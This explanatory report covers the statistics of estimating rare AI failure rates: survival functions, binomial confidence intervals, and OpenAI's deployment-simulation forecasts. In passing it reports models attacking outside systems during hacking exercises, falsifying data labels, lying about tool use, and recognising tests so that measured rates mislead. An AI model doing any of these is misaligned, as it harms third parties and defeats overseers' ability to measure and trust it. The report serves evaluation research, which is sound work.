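# Estimating the tail of an AI model's failure distribution from sampled outputs

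## Single outputs and populations of outputs

A large language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, and occasionally an answer is bad, such as instructions for something dangerous, an invented fact in a medical summary, or a command that deletes the wrong files. Developers and outside testers look for such answers before a release by sending the model a set of questions and checking its answers. Estimating the tail of the model's failure distribution means using that sample to infer how often and how badly the model will fail across all the inputs it will receive in use, including failures too rare to appear in the sample.

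Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Whatever the sample size, testers see outputs one at a time and have to draw conclusions about a population they will never see in full. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One complained that a single output from model A could also have come from model B. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run the same prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to bring out the rarer behaviours.

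### Queries, outputs and failures

A query is one input to the model, such as a user's message and the conversation before it. An output is one sampled response to a query. A failure is an output that meets a stated criterion for unwanted behaviour, and the judge is the person or program that applies the criterion.

The judge often gives a score, which is then converted to a yes or no. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to give each output a harm score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure. A different judge can give a very different count. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times. One judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, and found at least one failure for all 50 requests. Two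 other automated judges found at least one for 80% and 50% of the requests, and manual inspection found at least one for about 42%.

A model's outputs to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the model's picks are, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct texts among 1,000 answers that a model gave at temperature zero to the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 word fragments, then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". They differed because a server handles requests in batches, the batch size changes with the load, and the rounding errors in the arithmetic change with the batch size. Once the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic,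 all 1,000 answers were identical. Ordinary users can't control this, so for them an output is a random draw at any temperature.

This makes it natural to attach a probability to each query. The query failure probability p(x) is the chance that one output to query x is a failure:

p(x) = P(the judge labels an output to x as a failure).

Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each output to a fixed query as a Bernoulli trial, a toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p(x).

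Queries also come in different kinds and with different frequencies. The query distribution D is the population of queries, with their frequencies, to which an estimate refers. The failure rate f is the average query failure probability over that population:

f = average of p(x), with x drawn from D.

### Three levels of statement

With these terms one can separate three claims that everyday talk about model safety tends to run together.

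"This output failed" is a claim about one text. A competent judge can settle it by reading the text, as long as the criterion is clear.

"This query fails with probability p" is a claim about all the outputs the model might give to that query. A single output is weak evidence about p, since the observed failure rate from one output can only be 0 or 1, while p can be any value from 0 to 1.

The spread of failure probabilities across a query distribution describes the model in a given use. For example, nine queries in ten might never produce a failure, most of the rest might produce one in a thousand outputs, and a handful might produce one half the time. The failure rate f is the average of these probabilities, so it doesn't show how they vary between queries.

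A single output can give a misleading impression of how likely it was, as a real incident shows. Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models, during security exercises, reached the open internet through a misconfiguration. In one, an internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated companies, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The transcript alone is mildly reassuring, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten further actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. A language model graded the reruns, and Anthropic advises some caution about absolute rates from a single grader. In this report's terms, the transcript up to that point is the query, and the recorded ending was an unusual output to it.

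The failure probability of one query may differ greatly from that of the wider population of queries. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a query could shift its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise value of p for one query is a poor guide to p for similar queries. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores in general. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the report separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions.

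### At least one failure in n outputs

Suppose each output fails with probability p, independently of the others. One output avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and n outputs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one failure in n outputs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million outputs is 63%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues uses the same numbers, with the million outputs as a day's queries, and approximates this chance as np, which is 1. That is the correct average number of failures per day but too high as a probability, because about 37% of days would have no failure, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. The approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. With 10,000 outputs, for example, np is 0.01 and the exact chance is 0.00995.

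When the queries have different failure probabilities, the probability of at least one failure across one output to each of n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. It can be high even when each query's risk is low. For example, if 100,000 queries each fail once in 20,000 outputs, a few dozen outputs to one query would almost surely contain no failures, but one output to each query would produce at least one failure with probability 99.3%. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments that measured how likely a model was to give instructions for making dangerous substances.

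The independence assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, especially for agents, which take many actions in a row. Anthropic notes that its research model's 5.5% chance of backing off at any one stage might still add up to a likely stop if the decisions at successive stages are somewhat independent. With twenty fully independent stages, the chance of stopping at some point would be 1 − 0.945^20, or about 68%. If the decisions are strongly correlated, so that a model that carries on once will carry on again, that chance could stay near 5.5% however long the run is. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

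### Two models with the same failure rate

Two imaginary models both have a failure rate of 0.001. Model A has a 0.001 probability of failing on any given query, while Model B always fails on one query in 1,000 and never fails on the rest.

Suppose a tester sends each model 10,000 fresh queries and collects one output per query. Each output fails with probability 0.001 for both models, in model A because every query is slightly risky and in model B because that is the chance of drawing a bad query. The number of failures therefore has the same distribution for both, with an average of 10 and a value between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. The tester could not distinguish the models from these counts, however many times they repeated the test with new queries.

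With 100 outputs per query, models A and B give clearly different results. By the formula above, a query to model A produces at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and 95% of the queries with any failures have exactly one. For model B, only 0.1% of queries produce any failures, and those queries fail on all 100 outputs.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries, one output each: expected failures | 10 | 10 |
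| 10,000 queries, 100 outputs each: expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Queries with at least one failure in that larger test | about 950 | about 10 |
| Failures on such a query | usually 1 | 100 |

A developer can hope to find model B's bad queries and train or filter them away, but model A has no particular queries to fix. A user who gets a failure from model A can ask again, which doesn't help with model B. An attacker who sends model A any query 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. With model B, the attacker must first find a bad query, which then works every time.

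Real models are mixtures of these extremes, and tests by Angell and colleagues give some idea of the mixture. They gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no added tricks to get round the models' training. With one output per request at temperature zero, each model failed on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.0, Llama failed at least once on 74.0% of the requests and Qwen on 63.9%. The change of temperature may explain part of the increase, but most of these requests clearly have a small but nonzero failure probability, as with model A.

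A pooled average does not carry this information. Broadwater reports failures in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature zero, rising to about 7.6% at temperature 1.0, and takes the first figure as a sign of random failure even under cautious settings. It may be. But 5.5% is also what one would get from a set of prompts in which about one in eighteen fails every single time, with no randomness at all. (What repeated outputs can reveal in general is a longer story.)

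### Survival functions, quantiles and tails

Statisticians often describe a spread of values with the survival function, which gives the fraction of the population that exceeds each value. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where the function gives the fraction of people who live past a given age.

A third imaginary model, C, receives queries from a population of 1,000 equally common ones. Of these, 900 never fail, 90 fail with probability 0.001, nine fail with probability 0.01, and one fails with probability 0.5. The survival function of the failure probability therefore falls in steps, with 10% of queries above 0, 1% above 0.001, 0.1% above 0.01, and none above 0.5.

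A quantile gives the same information in reverse, starting from a fraction of queries and finding the corresponding value. For model C, the 50% quantile, or median, is 0. The 99% quantile is 0.001, because 1% of queries lie above it, and the 99.9% quantile is 0.01. For a deployment of n queries, the natural quantile is the threshold that the top one in n queries reach, which roughly indicates how bad the worst query will be.

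The tail is the part of a distribution beyond some high value, which the analyst chooses. If the tail for model C starts at 0.01, it contains a single query. That query accounts for 0.0005 of the model's failure rate of 0.00068, or nearly three quarters, and a tester who picked 100 of the 1,000 queries at random would have a 90% chance of missing it. Loosely speaking, a tail is heavy when very large values are rare but much more common than the bulk of the data would suggest. The exact definition compares the survival function with an exponential curve.

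For model A, every query has a failure probability of exactly 0.001, so the distribution has no tail. For model B, 0.1% of queries have a failure probability of 1 and the rest have a failure probability of 0.

### Three distributions with a tail

People who talk about "the tail" of a model's failures may have any of three distributions in mind.

One distribution is that of severity across outputs. Severity is a number that records how bad an output is, such as a harm score, the money an error cost, or the length of a runaway answer. The population consists of outputs, and the tail holds the worst of them. Monetary costs have no obvious ceiling, so their tail can be heavy. A harm score capped at 1 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, however large the real harm is. With a judge like the one Angell and colleagues used, the query failure probability is a point on a survival function,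 because it is the fraction of outputs to that query that score 0.75 or more.

Another distribution is that of failure probability across queries, which the example of model C describes. Its tail holds the queries most likely to produce a failure, and Jones and colleagues set out to forecast this upper end. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, this tail cannot be heavy in the strict sense either, although a few queries can account for most of the failures.

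The number of failures in a deployment also has a distribution, and its population is all the ways the same deployment might turn out. Suppose a deployment produces 10,000 outputs. If each output answers a fresh query, models A and B both give about 10 failures, as before. If an automated system instead sends 100 queries 100 times each, both models still average 10 failures, but model A gives about 10 and hardly ever none, while model B usually gives none. Model B gives no failures with probability 90.5%, exactly 100 with probability 9.1%, and 200 or more with probability 0.5%, so an operator who plans for 10 failures would be badly wrong about model B every time.

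A tail in one of these distributions does not imply a tail in another. Model A has no tail across queries, but its description doesn't limit how severe its failures can be. Model B could fail every time on the same few queries and delay the user by only ten seconds each time.

### What one output can establish

A single failure shows that the model's failure rate on a population of queries is above zero, however many successes follow, if the judge was right to call the output a failure and the query belongs to that population.

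One case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, and that can be important news. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as never before having seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly "in the real-world" without specific prompting. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs takes more than one case. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two security challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The count describes agents in that setting,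 and an office assistant built on the same model may have a rate thousands of times lower, or even zero.

A shocking output also doesn't show that a tail is heavy. *Fat Tails*, a set of reading notes on the work of the statistician and trader Nassim Taleb, argues that one 20-sigma event, a value 20 standard deviations from the average, rules out a thin tail, just as one black swan disproves "there are no black swans". The argument is very strong for a normal distribution, where values that far out have a probability below one in 10^88. But it requires a measured value and a standard deviation known from elsewhere, and a reader's appalled reaction to a text provides neither.

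Even a measured value many standard deviations above the average doesn't by itself show that a distribution has a heavy tail. People who count sigmas are implicitly referring to normal distributions, according to a comment under Cook's *Six sigma events*. An exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy by the usual definition, exceeds its average by 20 standard deviations about once in 1.3 billion draws. A service that answers billions of queries a day would see such a value on most days.

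A run of harmless outputs is also weak evidence of a light tail. If the failure rate is one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 outputs to fresh queries will all be harmless. Such a run is even weaker evidence about how severe failures are. If an agent's outputs cost nothing 9,999 times in 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of recording no cost, whether the remaining outputs cost ten dollars each or have no upper limit on their cost.

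## Choosing the queries and defining a failure

A failure rate depends on the model, the query distribution, the failure criterion, the running conditions and the unit being counted. Even for the same model, changing one of the others can change the rate by orders of magnitude.

Sometimes rewording the instructions is enough to change the failure rate, so an estimate applies to the wording that was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

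The criterion for failure matters just as much. OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor put 34 (0.063%) at level 3 or above, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It put another 13.62% at levels 1 and 2, where overstated confidence is a typical case. The same outputs therefore give a failure rate of 0.063% if failure starts at level 3, or 13.7% if it starts at level 1.

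The running conditions include the temperature, how much the model may reason before answering, and any filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates rates of harmful content for the model without its other safeguards. The company expects lower rates in its products, where those safeguards stop some of the harmful answers.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to provoke a failure that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from comparing these rates rest on comparing unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. For example, a tester who takes 100 outputs per query and counts the query as broken if any of them fails will report a much higher rate than a tester who takes one, even with the same model and queries.

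### The unit of count

Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages in 100,000 conversations with 25,000 users, and 100 of those messages are failures. The failure rate per message is 0.01%, but the rates per conversation and per user depend on how the failures cluster.

| Unit | Number in the week | Rate if 100 users get one failure each | Rate if ten users get ten failures each, in one conversation |
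|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| User | 25,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Real traffic does cluster by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress in users, not model failures, but the same arithmetic applies. The news site Gizmodo combined these rates with the company's figure of about 18 billion messages a week and got 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages, or about three such messages per affected person. The average user sent about 22 messages a week, so if the signs had been scattered at random over all messages, about 0.22% of users would have shown one, roughly three times the estimated 0.07%.

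Counting errors per claim can also give a different result from counting them per response. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per response. As a hypothetical example, a response with 10 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, has an 18.3% chance of containing an error. With 13 claims at 1.5% each, the chance is 17.8%, although each claim is a quarter less likely to be wrong.

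The gap can be even wider for agents, since one task may involve hundreds of tool calls (actions such as running a command or opening a file). If each call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a failure, a task with 300 calls has about a 3% chance of containing at least one failure.

### Where the queries come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of queries, usually public. Testers can use it to compare two models on identical inputs, but its designers chose the queries to cover a subject, and the mix seldom matches the frequencies of any real deployment. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests, so their results support a claim about those requests, and perhaps about others written in the same way.

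Adversarial prompts are queries that someone wrote or selected because they make models fail. A failure on one of them shows that a behaviour is possible, and a falling rate from one model to the next suggests that developers are fixing known weaknesses. But the failure rate on these prompts can be very different from the rate in use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.5's system card reports a failure rate of 17.8% on the harassment prompts in that set, about 320 times its estimate of 0.056% of turns in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic.

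Synthetic prompts, which researchers or language models write to order, can cover situations that no user has produced yet, like AISI's hacking exercise. Whoever writes the prompts chooses how often each situation appears, so a failure rate measured on them does not carry over to deployment, but a ranking of models might. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked models by how often a judge found something wrong with their answers in ordinary public conversations. This ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic scenarios, on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that both covered. The agreement may mean that failures in ordinary chats are informative about high-stakes behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, and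 not the rare and serious ones that its scenarios target.

In a beta test, a limited group uses the model before its general release. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5. Beta testers invent new uses and react to what the model does, which is impossible with a prepared set of queries, but they are few and the developer usually picks them. If 200 partners send 1,000 queries each, a failure that randomly affects one query in 100,000 will turn up about twice. If the failure occurs only in a kind of work that one customer in 1,000 does, there is an 82% chance that none of the partners does that work.

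Replayed user conversations come closest to the deployment distribution. They are also the only source here for which a developer has published a systematic comparison of forecast rates with rates after release.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start from recent conversations with a model Y already in use, with identifying details automatically removed. They pick user messages uniformly at random and, for each one, keep only the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message. The candidate model X then writes the next response, and a language-model judge labels it for 20 categories of failure, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on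 the list.

The prefix h plays the part of the query. If p_X(h) is the probability that X fails on h, the replay estimates

r(X → Y) = average of p_X(h), with h drawn from Y's traffic.

The developer wants r(X), the same average with h drawn from the traffic X will receive after release. Once X is released, the same judge labels a sample of that traffic, and the researchers compare the average over this sample with the pre-release average. The judge's errors affect both averages, so agreement between them does not show that the judge is right.

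The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, while those for the earlier models were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

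### How the forecasts turned out

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). These cases are pooled over three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four and the Challenging Prompts in two. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not detect a change. With the other categories included, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

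The paper also gives the forecast and real rates for GPT-5.4 in all 20 categories. Six of them, per 100,000 responses, are:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
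| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts in the paper's table have the same median, though the paper's text does not state this figure. The summary adds that errors at the extreme can be "roughly 10x larger". The largest GPT-5.4 error in the paper is a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

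To see where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Because the queries match, any gap between the replay and reality comes from the technical environment, such as tools that behave differently. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. For this release, at least, the change in queries mattered less than the technical environment. The team says it has since fixed the most likely cause, a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production.

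A much cheaper forecast is that nothing will change. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat it, and the results do not support them. They scored each forecast rate p against the K failures observed in N responses with

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is larger the more surprising the outcome is under the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Before the team corrected a transcription error in one of the old rates, the simulation had been slightly ahead (p = 0.20). It had the smaller error factor in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. So simulation is worth most when behaviour changes a lot, and nobody knows in advance whether it will.

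The Challenging Prompts gave worse estimates of the failure rate in use. To convert the failure rate on these prompts, x, into the rate in use, q, the team fitted a line for each category, log q = α log x + β, using only three earlier models. For extremist content, this predicted 0.1 failures per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 4.6. The simulation was more accurate than the converted rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), though the team does not count this as a confirmed prediction because it had corrected the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

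OpenAI says that replaying conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, even a million replays would have less than a 10% chance of producing it. Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more examples than measuring a known one. For their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues set the detectable rate at about 1 in 35,000, or about 20 examples in 700,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. It found nothing new. In retrospect, an audit of replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

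Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Using 100,000 of these as prefixes gave an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents than in the rest. This is to be expected, because about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

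### What replay misses

Replay tests the new model on the old model's queries. If the mix of queries changes after the release (a distribution shift), the failure rate can change even though each query's failure probability stays the same. Suppose 99% of queries are ordinary chat, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and 1% are agent tasks, with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The failure rate is then about 2 in 100,000. If the new model is so good at agent tasks that users send more of them, and their share rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to about 11 in 100,000.

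A tester who foresees this shift can give the agent tasks more weight. With entirely new kinds of query there is nothing to reweight. If they make up a share ε of the new traffic, and the old kinds keep their relative frequencies, the most one can say is that

(1 − ε) · r(X → Y) ≤ r(X) ≤ (1 − ε) · r(X → Y) + ε.

With a replay rate of 0.01% and ε = 1%, the upper limit is about 1%, a hundred times the replay rate. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that the model fails on every new query, but replaying more queries cannot lower it.

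Williams and colleagues also left some existing uses out of their ChatGPT forecasts: temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, traffic from other companies' software and from OpenAI's coding product, and conversations of users who do not allow their data to be used for improving models. They excluded the same traffic when they measured the rates after release, so the agreement between forecast and outcome is evidence only about the traffic they included.

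Users also adapt to a model. If they discover a phrasing that makes it fail half the time, and one query in 10,000 comes to use that phrasing, this adds 5 failures per 100,000 queries, which is more than GPT-5.4's whole rate for extremist content. Replay cannot include the phrasing, because nobody had a reason to use it on the old model.

Replay also generates only one new response per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier answers in the prefix, and a user who had received different ones would have written different messages. A model that encourages a user's delusion slightly more at each turn could therefore look harmless on every prefix and still do damage over forty turns. The team says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. That is some evidence that one response is enough for estimating common failures in ordinary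 chats, but much weaker evidence for failures that need a long conversation to develop.

Finally, rates drift while a model is in service. In the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, may have caused some of the drift. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study date from December 2025 and January 2026, while the real GPT-5.4 rates come from two weeks in March. The researchers now suspect they should have used only the most recent traffic.

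Agents are harder to test in practice because their tools read and change things outside the conversation, and an untested model could delete real files. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult more information, including the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

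### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect sample of queries is of little use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose it takes a share a of the test queries for a test, and fails with probability p₁ on those and p₀ on the others. The measured failure rate is then

a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₀.

The same formula holds in deployment with a different share, b. If a is 99%, b is 5%, p₁ is zero and p₀ is 0.001, the failure rate is 0.001% in the test and 0.095% in deployment, which is 95 times as high. A larger test sample would estimate the test rate more precisely but would not reduce this difference.

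Shares like these are realistic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether finished transcripts came from tests. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional tests, 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment much less often, in 26.8% of runs on one group of tests, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

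Real and replayed conversations could match on average but still differ on the queries that matter. In the comments on a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked whether remarks about testing cluster in safety-relevant scenarios. A reply said that tool errors are one trigger for these remarks and seem to occur in both real and replayed conversations. The paper notes that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so remarks about testing and misaligned behaviour may well occur in the same conversations.

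The newer Astra fits less well. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, though those came from several different models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is better evidence for the comparison between the two models than for Astra's absolute rate, because the excluded tasks may have been the riskier ones and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The newsletter Transformer called it worrying that Astra combines awareness of tests with written reasoning that is harder to monitor and that the model can control.

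Apollo Research, an outside tester, had the same problem. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

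The bias can also make the model look worse than it is. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. AISI says it is unclear how far this explains Astra's behaviour in the hacking exercises, so the 12% could be too high or too low for real systems, even under the same instructions.

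## Estimating an overall failure rate and its uncertainty

In the simplest case, a tester who has chosen a query distribution and a failure criterion draws n queries independently from the distribution, collects one output for each and labels every output correctly. Each output is then a failure with probability f, the failure rate, even if some queries are more likely to cause failures than others. Real tests rarely meet these conditions, but this case shows how much data rare failures require even under ideal conditions.

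### Precision depends on the number of failures

The number of failures X follows a binomial distribution,

P(X = k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · f^k · (1 − f)^(n − k),

with an average of nf and a variance of nf(1 − f). The estimate of f is X/n. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically lands from f, is √(f(1 − f)/n). Dividing by f gives the relative error:

√((1 − f)/(nf)) ≈ 1/√(nf) when f is small.

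Since nf is the expected number of failures, a test that finds about 100 failures has a relative error of 10%, and one that finds about four has a relative error of 50%, however many outputs were sampled. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, finding 100 failures takes about a million outputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues write the same formula as n ≈ f/ε², where ε is the standard error, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They need ten million outputs to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

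| True failure rate | Outputs for a 10% relative error | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

If each output costs one cent to generate and label, estimating the failure rate with a 10% relative standard error costs about $10,000 when the rate is one in 10,000 and $1 million when it is one in a million. Sampling likely failures more often and then reweighting them can reduce the number of outputs needed.

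### Intervals when failures are few

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent values has a nearly normal distribution. Miller (2024) recommends this interval in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for language-model evaluations with many questions.

With 3 failures in 10,000 outputs, the standard error is 1.7 per 10,000 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 10,000. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is also too low. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model never fails.

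Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that on small tests this interval contains the true success rate less often than it should. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is much worse when failures are rare, even with a large sample. If f is one in 10,000 and the tester collects 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval contains f only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests find no failures. The threshold of a "few hundred datapoints" in the full title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues is therefore a poor guide for rare failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) had already warned in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that textbook rules for when the approximation is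 safe cannot be trusted.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. For k observed failures, its limits solve

P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper limit.

For 3 failures in 10,000, the lower limit is 0.6 per 10,000, because at that rate only 2.5% of tests would produce three or more failures. The upper limit is 8.8 per 10,000, because at that rate only 2.5% of tests would produce three or fewer. The limits differ by a factor of 14.

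| Method | 3 failures in 10,000 (95% interval, per 10,000) | No failures in 10,000 (95% interval, per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| Wilson | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0 to 3.8 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1 to 8.8 | 0.03 to 3.7 |

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of f, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when no failures are observed. The Bayesian interval starts with every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely.

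Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time for every f and n, but they are wider than necessary for most of them. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval. However, their simulations included few rates close to zero, where the Wilson interval can also fail. For example, when the expected number of failures is 0.17, it contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single failure pushes its lower limit above the true rate. This error overstates the danger, but a safety claim depends on the upper limit, which is nearly the same for the last three methods in the table.

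For AISI's hacking exercises with GPT-6 Astra, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 9% to 15% for the 60 malicious runs out of 499, and 0.05% to 1.4% for the 2 out of 500 under the clearer instructions. If the runs were independent, chance cannot explain the difference between the two sets of instructions, but the lower rate is still uncertain, since the top of its interval is about 30 times the bottom.

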